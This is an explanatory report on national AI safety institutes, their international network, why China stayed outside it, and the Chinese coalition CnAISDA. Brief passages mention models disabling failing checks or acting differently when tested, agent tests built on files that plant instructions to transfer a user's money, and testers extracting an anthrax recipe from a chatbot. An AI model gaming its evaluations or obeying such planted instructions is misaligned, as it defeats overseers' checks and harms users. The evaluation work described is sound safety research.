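# China's absence from the AI safety institute network, and the Chinese counterpart bodies

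## What AI safety institutes and their international network do

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore each founded one in the months after the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next*. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network (the Network), which compares testing methods and runs some tests jointly. China, the world's second AI power, is not a member, and Chinese institutions have since set up a counterpart.

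Much of the institutes' work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. For example, an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack infrastructure, or escape human control. The models of most concern are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time. A model at the frontier one year is usually well behind it the next. The Atlantic Council noted in 2024 that the field had not settled how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one.

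### The British and American institutes

The British institute (UK AISI) is the larger of the two best-known ones. The UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. That day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, added that the institute's work would not change.

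*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished in The Indian Express, describes four experts in a government building in London who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Britain's institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. The institute has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding.

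On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing their models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in them, and defend American interests against foreign regulation. The British announcement contains no such duties. CAISI's position on Chinese evaluators is hard to understand without knowing that it is both a scientific laboratory and a part of American efforts to compete with China.

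By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article also cites two former officials who said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

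The British change from "Safety" to "Security" is difficult to reproduce in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both. It is used in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). A Chinese institute or standard with *anquan* in its title may deal with dangerous accidents, hacking, prohibited political speech or all three, but an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". The English name of a Chinese body is therefore weak evidence of what the body tests.

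### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It has roughly four steps. The Network's third joint exercise is a good example of them because the members published its design in detail. The exercise dealt with AI agents, which are systems that use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and carry out a series of actions on their own.

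First, evaluators choose a risk and state what they want to measure. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity.

The members then build the tasks. For fraud and leaks, they took most of the tasks from public collections and adapted them for agents by changing requests for instructions into orders to carry out the act. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that required the agent to open a file containing a malicious instruction, such as to send the user's money to a third party. The tools were simulated, so failures had no real-world effect.

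The third step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge, because the question was poorly worded, or because its safeguards led it to refuse, and a low score alone does not show which. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because poor elicitation can make a model seem safer than it is.

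The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the network has been called since December 2025, published guidance that covers elicitation in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators divide their questions into three separate sets. They use the first, often only two to five questions, to explore. They adjust prompts and settings on the second, the tuning set, which typically contains 70–80% of the items. They report results only from the remaining questions, which they have not looked at before. Tuning prompts on the same questions used for the reported results makes the model look better than it is, and the members count this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

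In the fraud and leakage tests, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, so doing part of the harm was a fail. Two other AI models acted as judges, and human annotators then assessed each run themselves. The pass rate was the share of all tasks that the humans marked as passes. Seah and colleagues also calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the human and the judging model disagreed, excluding tasks the human could not classify.

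A model's test score can be misleading even when the evaluation is done carefully. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes look up the answers online or disable checks they are failing, and that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. The network advises keeping full records and reading them, especially the unusual ones. Outsiders who see only the final percentage can verify very little of this.

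### What institutes can do together

Cooperation between institutes covers three activities that differ a good deal in what they expose.

The lightest form of cooperation is sharing methods. Institutes exchange test designs, scoring rules, software and experience of what went wrong, but not models. Even this has limits, because a detailed test for biological or cyber risk can itself help an attacker. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about aims and methods combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators hold back hazardous datasets and the details of how they broke a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument.

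In joint testing, institutes from several countries run an agreed test and compare results. This is simplest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anyone with the hardware can then test the model without the developer's agreement or even knowledge. Governments can therefore also examine each other's models without diplomacy. For example, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI has evaluated several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

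The most sensitive activity is testing an unreleased model under a confidential agreement with its developer. The institute learns what the model can do before the public does, and may learn of weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that the institute's findings came out six days after the announcement. Two governments can also test a model together before its release, and NIST lists one such test by the American and British institutes among its work.

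A good reason to refuse a Chinese institute access to an unreleased American model may not be a reason to avoid comparing scoring methods with that institute. Arguments about China and "the institutes" often fail to distinguish these two kinds of cooperation.

### The International Network

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in May 2024. It began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described it as a forum for technical expertise and named four areas of work: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common practices for testing it, developing shared ways of interpreting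 the tests, and including countries at all levels of development.

Under the statement, work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". The statement does not require members to share anything, and it does not mention unreleased models.

The members' joint work has been testing public models. In an exercise published in February 2025, they asked two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, questions in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and used other AI models to grade the answers. Human experts then found errors in the automated grades in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

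The members were checking their own methods more than the models. They said the results were not a judgement on whether either model was safe or fit for release, and they said the same about the later exercise on agents. The United States contributed analysis to the language exercise. Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the agent exercise, although it remained a member of the Network.

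In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a closer focus on the science of measurement and presented public trust as a condition for the adoption of AI.

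The first substantial document to come from the new emphasis was the guidance on automated evaluation, produced in July 2026 when the members met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers, and it assumes that evaluators will use existing tests rather than build new ones. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and "human uplift" studies, which measure whether a model makes a person better at a task than, for example, an internet search would. These methods bear most directly on weapons and cyber-attacks, so the common guidance covers the less sensitive kinds of testing.

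The guidance is also public, so testing laboratories in non-member countries such as China can follow it too. The members wrote it for independent evaluators and observed that governments "in the Network and outside of it" will need good measurement. Members have said that they will turn to agents next. In early 2026 they had not settled how much evaluators should disclose about concerning capabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

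Membership in the Network does not bring access to unreleased models. Institutes get confidential access before release through national agreements with developers or through bilateral arrangements between governments. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration withdrew a request that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not give UK AISI their new models before release, according to a Daily Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request had led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Washington changed its mind after lobbying by the British AI minister. Britain was the Network's coordinator throughout. Since that role did not secure access to an American model for a close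 ally, ordinary membership would not have secured it for China.

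## How China came to be left out of the network

China took part in the first two summits on AI safety but never joined the Network, the smaller group of governments that grew out of them. The best-documented reason is that the American organisers wanted to start with countries they considered like-minded. China also had no official safety institute when the Network formed, although at least two of the founding members had none either. No government appears to have explained the decision in full.

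### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite opposition that DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes as "fierce". Some American officials reportedly opposed the invitation too, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the week the Network first met. Beijing sent a delegation of academics led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Days earlier, China's foreign ministry had published the Global AI Governance Initiative, its proposal for how countries should govern AI.

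The British hosts invited Chinese government representatives to some meetings but not others. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) compares this with one of several ways the Network could include China without making it a full member.

China then signed the summit's declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". A research network is looser than a group of government institutes, so the phrase did not promise China membership in such a group. But Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the same summit, with the Chinese delegation present. China can fairly point out that it endorsed an inclusive network and was left out of the one that followed.

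### Seoul, May 2024

Chinese representatives also attended the second summit. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that develops language models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers voluntarily agreed, among other things, to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. By November, Adan and colleagues knew of only three companies that had published one: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

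Ten countries and the European Union signed the texts from which the Network grew, and China was not among them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the signatories affirmed the need to "actively include" a wide range of voices in discussions of AI governance. Yet there were fewer than half as many countries as at Bletchley six months before, where 28 had signed. The statement of intent for the institutes described a network "among key partners", a much narrower phrase than "internationally inclusive".

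Neither DigiChina nor Elmgren and Guest report whether anyone offered China the statement to sign. Their accounts therefore leave open whether China's absence was at least partly its own choice or whether the governments that drafted the statement left China out.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network in Seoul. The next day Shapiro (2024), of the American broadcaster NPR, asked her how well its safeguards could work without China, which exports AI technology to many countries. She answered that the United States ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part. "We are beginning with our like-minded countries," she said, adding that there was "work to do with China". Earlier in the interview she had described like-minded countries as those that believe in democracy and oppose civil rights abuses.

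That description excludes China because of its political system, whatever the quality of its testing laboratories. Raimondo still thought the United States and China could agree on a common standard to stop anyone applying AI to nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. American and Chinese officials had met that month for a dialogue on AI risk and safety, so the US government was willing to discuss the subject with China outside the Network.

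### San Francisco, November 2024

In September the American government announced that the Network would first meet in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, and named its ten initial members, which did not include China. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) quotes Raimondo on coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners".

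It was less clear whether individual Chinese scientists would be invited. In an Associated Press interview carried in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, Raimondo said officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She did not mention Chinese scientists specifically, but the report placed her remark next to China's absence from the list. Elmgren and Guest took it as a hint that some might be invited, as did Adan and colleagues. Raimondo also repeated that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI for nuclear weapons and bioterrorism.

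The fact sheet for the meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, listed "scientists from non-Network governments" among those who would join the members' experts, again without naming a country. Elmgren and Guest wrote the week of the meeting that China was not invited. DigiChina later reported that individual Chinese experts, from institutions whose work resembles that of a safety institute, attended some of the meetings. Both accounts can be true if the organisers invited individuals but not the Chinese state.

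By then, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the Network's pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. The test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and one type of factual error. Meta had published the model's weights, so a Chinese laboratory could have run similar tests on its own. But it could not have discussed its work with the members, who found that small differences in method can affect the results.

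The same fact sheet announced an American task force on testing AI for national security. It brought the US AI Safety Institute together with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency, and its purposes included preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation. The US institute led this task force and also chaired the Network. An institute with both jobs would have found it very awkward to admit a Chinese government body as an ordinary partner.

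### Why China was absent

The Network had no published admission rules by which to judge China. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network had no formal procedures for judging eligibility or making decisions. They thought it was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. The members planned to discuss governance and structure in San Francisco, but they do not appear to have published any admission rules since.

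In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS put nine questions to the members, including whether the Network would stay a closed group or open to any country that wanted to join. CSIS favoured wider membership but suggested that candidates first show they had enough expertise to contribute. It also noted that the Seoul statement did not mention voting, which left the members to act by consensus or by opting in. If admission worked by consensus, a single objection would have been enough to keep China out.

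There were no rules for membership, so the evidence is in whom the organisers chose. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are represented only through the European Union, not as separate members. Kenya became a member without signing. Since signing was neither necessary nor sufficient for separate membership, China's missing signature does not explain much by itself.

DigiChina lists three explanations that observers discussed privately. One is that China had not set up an institute in time, because of bureaucratic friction or because it had no precedent for such a body. This explanation has some merit, since the Commerce Department said that each member would send experts from its institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and in November 2024 China had not named a national body for this role. DigiChina concluded that the lack of an institute at least partly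 kept China from formally joining.

Elmgren and Guest describe why China found it difficult to name an AI safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that hoped to be promoted to the national level, and groups within the central government may also have been competing over the institute's staff, location and goals. Existing institutes differed too much to offer a clear template that could settle these disputes. Prestige was also a concern, because a government with ambitions to lead on AI governance would be copying an idea from Britain and the United States.

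The lack of an institute made it easier to leave China out, but it does not explain the decision, because the organisers did not hold other countries to this standard. Neither Kenya nor Australia had an institute in November 2024, and CSIS found that neither had clearly said it would establish one. China had candidates for an "equivalent" office, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that was already evaluating AI models. The American hosts could have asked Beijing to send a delegation from CAICT, much as Australia and Kenya sent delegations without having an institute.

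The explanation that the organisers wanted like-minded partners has better support, because the official in charge gave it herself when an interviewer asked about China. It also fits the language of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which described the planned network in May as cooperation "with our allies" and used similar wording in September. It explains how Kenya could join without an institute or a signature. Adan and colleagues also note that the United States had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

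Raimondo said "beginning", and her department called the ten founders "initial" members, so her words set out who would join first without permanently barring China. She also spoke only for the United States. Britain had brought China to Bletchley over American objections, and in October 2024 a UK AISI delegation met the new Beijing institute in Beijing. The British may well have been more relaxed about Chinese participation than the Americans were, but it is not publicly known whether they or any other member argued for it in 2024.

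The last explanation is that Beijing itself hesitated. Elmgren and Guest argue that it would have been embarrassing for China to create an institute on a Western model in order to join a Western-led club, and then not be invited. If Chinese officials expected the United States to block them, they had less reason to create an institute. The expected exclusion may therefore be part of the reason China named no institute, which in turn left the organisers with no Chinese institute to invite.

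The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Elmgren and Guest infer the motive from China's situation and cite no Chinese official who stated it. China was clearly interested in taking part. It had attended both summits, and in July 2024 two of its most prominent computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the network. DigiChina also found a website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name as the body that China would present the following February. The website named no people or organisations. In late October and early November, experts in Beijing remarked that China had still not announced its institute. Somebody may have had a plan ready and waited. Fear of a refusal could explain the delay, but so could the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai.

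Nearly all of this information comes from a few outside researchers, and Oliver Guest is an author of two of the main accounts. DigiChina wrote in February 2025 that the "back story remains unclear", and it still seems unclear.

### China's status since 2025

In February 2025, just before the third summit, in Paris, China introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The summit's official list of side events called it the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute, and CnAISDA said on its website that it represented China in dealings with such institutions abroad. The site was only in English, which suggests that its founders meant it for foreign institutes. DigiChina thought the new body might open the way for China to join the Network but expected opposition to continue, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that heightened the sense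 of competition.

China had still not joined the network by July 2026, when the AI Security Institute listed the same ten members that had met in San Francisco. If the lack of a counterpart had been the only obstacle, China could have expected to join during those seventeen months.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The list of members had not changed at all, so China's absence may partly reflect a group that had stopped growing. CnAISDA is also an unusual counterpart because it is a consortium of existing institutions, and DigiChina saw no clear sign at its launch that it was a formal government office. That alone need not disqualify it, since CSIS found that Singapore's institute sits inside a university and South Korea's inside a government-funded research organisation, but other members could reasonably ask whether CnAISDA speaks for the Chinese government.

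American policy had also changed. Elmgren and Guest predicted in November 2024 that Washington might become less willing to engage with China under the incoming Trump administration. By June 2025 the Commerce Department had told the renamed American institute to assess adversaries' AI systems. A refusal to admit China in 2025 or 2026 could therefore have had different causes from the 2024 decision. The timing also fits poorly with the theory that fear of embarrassment held Beijing back, because China named its counterpart when its chances of American approval were probably worse than before. The deciding factor may have been France's offer of a place on the summit programme, where CnAISDA could appear in public without asking the Network for anything.

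The Network formed without China, and there seems to be no public report that China has since applied to join, that the members have invited it, or that they have turned it down. Such approaches often happen in private, so there may have been some that went unreported. Still, "excluded" is a stronger word than the public record since 2025 supports.

China may also want membership less than it did. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said the United Nations should play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). That statement alone is weak evidence of a change, because China had often said the same before 2024 while still attending Western-led summits. A more substantial change came in July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation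 Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China had proposed. No major Western democracy joined, but AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) lists Kenya among the signatories, so at least one member of the Network also has a formal tie to the Chinese-led body.

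## The China AI Safety and Development Association and other Chinese counterparts

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. Several of its members test AI models, but CnAISDA itself has no known testing programme. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of how it was formed, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

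### From a conference panel to Paris

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s, but China showed little sign of planning a national AI safety institute before June 2024. That month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, held a panel on AI safety at its yearly conference. Replying to comments by the US-based AI researcher Max Tegmark, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute.

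In July the Communist Party's leaders met for their Third Plenum, which set out economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It listed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, without specifying which AI risks the system should address. An official explainer referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology".

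The decision did not commit China to founding an institute. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the leaders could have been thinking of censorship or hacking as much as of dangerous models. Some people in the field still took the decision as a sign that the leadership cared about advanced AI, and rumours of a Chinese institute began to spread.

Several groups then tried to become that institute. A Shanghai body had launched in July, a Beijing one followed in September, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, who went on to lead the Beijing body, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

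This is exactly how DigiChina translates CnAISDA's Chinese name, which also appeared on the anonymous website archived that month. It is unclear whether Zeng's project grew into CnAISDA or other people took over the name.

CnAISDA launched publicly in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event, where the founders presented proposals for international cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports that Chinese state media covered the launch extensively but that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the new body. The coverage suggests that the authorities at least approved of CnAISDA, since state media would be unlikely to promote an unauthorised group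 that claimed to represent China.

Observers disagree about why China chose a coalition. Singer and colleagues think it spared the government from choosing among institutions with competing claims. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, suggests that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government may not have decided what it wanted. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe the arrangement as deliberate. They think Beijing often governs important technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping institutions.

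The months of competing bids make the first two explanations more likely. If the government had planned a coalition from the start, groups in Beijing and Shanghai would have had less reason to compete for the role. But China may since have found that the compromise suits it, which would explain why the coalition looked like a deliberate model by 2026.

### The eight members

Concordia AI divides the members into three groups. The first consists of universities and research institutes:

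- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is China's leading university for science and engineering. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there.
- Peking University is another of the country's top universities.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state research institute, where Zeng Yi is a professor.

The second group consists of state-backed laboratories:

- BAAI develops advanced AI and brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together.
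- Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own language models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is a research institute led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

The last two members are government think tanks:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry, tests AI models and has a leading role in the main Chinese alliance of AI companies.
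- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) belongs to the same ministry, does research for the government and supports industry associations.

Unlike the other institutions in CnAISDA, CCID has little connection to AI and had been a small player in international discussions of AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it seems to do for more than twenty industry bodies, or that it may represent the interests of industrial development against those of safety. Another part of CCID works with the military industry, offering testing services and helping to incubate and convert the products of "military-civilian innovation". This could make foreign governments wary of CnAISDA even if CCID's role in it is purely administrative.

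BAAI is a more immediate problem for American partners. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers with listed organisations. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up article by Singer and his co-authors published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, explains that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact. But the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and a cautious American official might well avoid a meeting rather than seek legal advice.

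### The people behind it

CnAISDA announced no director at its launch. Its website named ten experts without explaining their roles. Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build CnAISDA, each with a different kind of influence.

Andrew Yao's influence comes from his scientific reputation. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. Many graduates of his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, the "Yao Class", have gone on to leading Chinese AI companies and laboratories. He is unusually blunt about AI's risks. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

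Xue Lan, dean of the Institute for AI International Governance, is closer to policymaking. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her. She leads a Tsinghua centre on international security that has held unofficial talks on AI with American think tanks for years. She announced CnAISDA at another event in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article, where she described it as China's equivalent of the other institutes.

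Zeng Yi has the most experience at the United Nations, where he served on an advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council. In China he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He is one of the experts listed on CnAISDA's website and also directs the Beijing municipal institute, which is not a member of the association.

According to Singer and colleagues, these experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, whereas the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. CnAISDA's lack of authority over Chinese developers is consistent with this, since a government concerned mainly about dangerous Chinese models would have had more reason to grant it that authority. But China already had regulators with such authority, so CnAISDA's design is only modest evidence of what the country's leaders think about the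 risks.

### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It also puts its experts in a better position to advise the government. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could not identify any staff, research team or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself. Geopolitechs called it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that it still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

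CnAISDA has still been active, mostly at the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every July. In 2025 it held several panels there with Chinese and foreign experts, on topics including risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing about these ideas for the first time.

At the same conference, CnAISDA reissued voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original version in December 2024 through the industry alliance that works with CAICT. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models. The new version, which DeepSeek did not sign, put slightly more weight on international cooperation and on preventing risks from advanced AI.

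This is the clearest case of CnAISDA work aimed at Chinese developers. But the commitments came from CAICT and its alliance, and CnAISDA mostly lent its name to them. CAICT had also followed up in early 2025 by asking the companies for details of their safety teams and test data.

CnAISDA's advisory work is harder to trace. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership.

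In October 2026 the party and the State Council issued guidelines that called for the same three systems, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The leadership may have reached this position without CnAISDA's help, since the Third Plenum had made AI safety a goal seven months before the association's launch. The guidelines left government agencies to work out the standards and enforcement.

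### How it compares with other institutes

UK AISI and CnAISDA are very different bodies, even though both count as their country's AI safety institute.

| | CnAISDA | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition of existing institutions that claims government support | Government organisation, newly created for the purpose |
| Money | No known budget of its own | £50 million a year at its founding |
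| Staff | No known dedicated staff | More than 100 full-time |
| Unreleased models | No known access | Access through agreements with developers |

The British figures in the table are from Singer and colleagues, and the gap has probably widened since. In October 2026, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, put UK AISI's annual budget at nearly $90 million and the American center's at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press's figure of $10 million. The American center has evaluated several Chinese models, so an institute can do useful work on much less than Britain spends, though it would be difficult without any staff.

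The table understates Chinese capacity because it covers only what CnAISDA can do in its own name, without relying on its members. Those members have many researchers and a good deal of equipment. For example, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports.

Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the strongest technical evaluator in China, has legal authority to demand models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. UK AISI also depends on agreements with developers, as its temporary loss of access in 2026 showed. But UK AISI has repeatedly obtained unreleased models and published findings about them, while CnAISDA is not known to have done either.

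CnAISDA more closely resembles the institutes of Canada, France and India. All three countries divided the work among existing organisations instead of creating a single new agency, and France and India announced theirs only weeks before the Paris summit. Canada and France are members of the Network, so a coalition can join, and CnAISDA's structure alone is a poor reason to turn China down.

CnAISDA differs from these three in its official standing. Its founders claimed government support at the launch, but no official had publicly confirmed it at that point. It also differs in its focus. Its founders raised catastrophic risks, which had been the main concern of the first British and American institutes, whereas France and India did not discuss a possible loss of human control over advanced AI when they announced their institutes. In its stated purpose, CnAISDA is therefore closer to the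 original UK AISI than some of the institutes that democracies have founded since.

### Two names and an uncertain sponsor

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

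The Chinese name may simply follow the official word order, which puts development before safety. China's rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and safety, and DigiChina notes that balancing the two is one of Xi's central messages. The English name departs from that order, so it is better evidence of a deliberate choice, presumably to match the names of the foreign institutes.

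The English name also drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Fu's article used "network", which suggests the translation was not yet settled. The founders may have preferred "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Chinese term has stayed the same and describes the body more accurately.

It is less clear which part of the government backs CnAISDA. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support" but did not name a ministry. The industry ministry is one candidate, because both CAICT and CCID belong to it. The science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have also shaped Chinese AI rules.

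Singer and colleagues thought in mid-2025 that the sponsor might instead be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful state planning agency. By October, an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. This makes the NDRC a more likely sponsor, but an official can confirm government support without their own agency being in charge.

An agreement with CnAISDA could mean quite different things to a foreign institute depending on whether the NDRC or the internet regulator had approved it. The NDRC's main responsibility is the economy, and it could coordinate several ministries. The internet regulator has more direct power over AI companies, but much of its work concerns political content.

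### The Beijing and Shanghai institutes

Neither of the municipal institutes that launched in 2024 is a member of CnAISDA. If the aim was to avoid favoring either institute, leaving out both may have been easier than admitting only one, but nobody involved seems to have explained why they were left out.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance calls itself Beijing-AISI, which a foreign reader could easily mistake for the national body's name. It works as an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, which has the rank of a province. Under Zeng it appears to evaluate Chinese models. His group has also developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks and AI agents acting on their own. Researchers associated with the institute took part in the 2026 Shanghai conference alongside CnAISDA and its members, so the institute is still active and in contact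 with them.

Much less is known about the Shanghai institute. DigiChina describes it only as a group with a name similar to the Beijing institute's. The Shanghai institute is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a far more prominent organization and a member of CnAISDA. When analysts write that "Shanghai" is building China's capacity to test advanced models, they usually mean the laboratory.

### Whom researchers would have chosen

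Before CnAISDA existed, foreign institutes that wanted to talk to China had to work out whom to approach. The most systematic attempt to help them was *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 study by Elmgren and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They looked for institutions with government links that did similar work to the British and American institutes, which they divided into technical research and evaluations, safety standards, and international cooperation.

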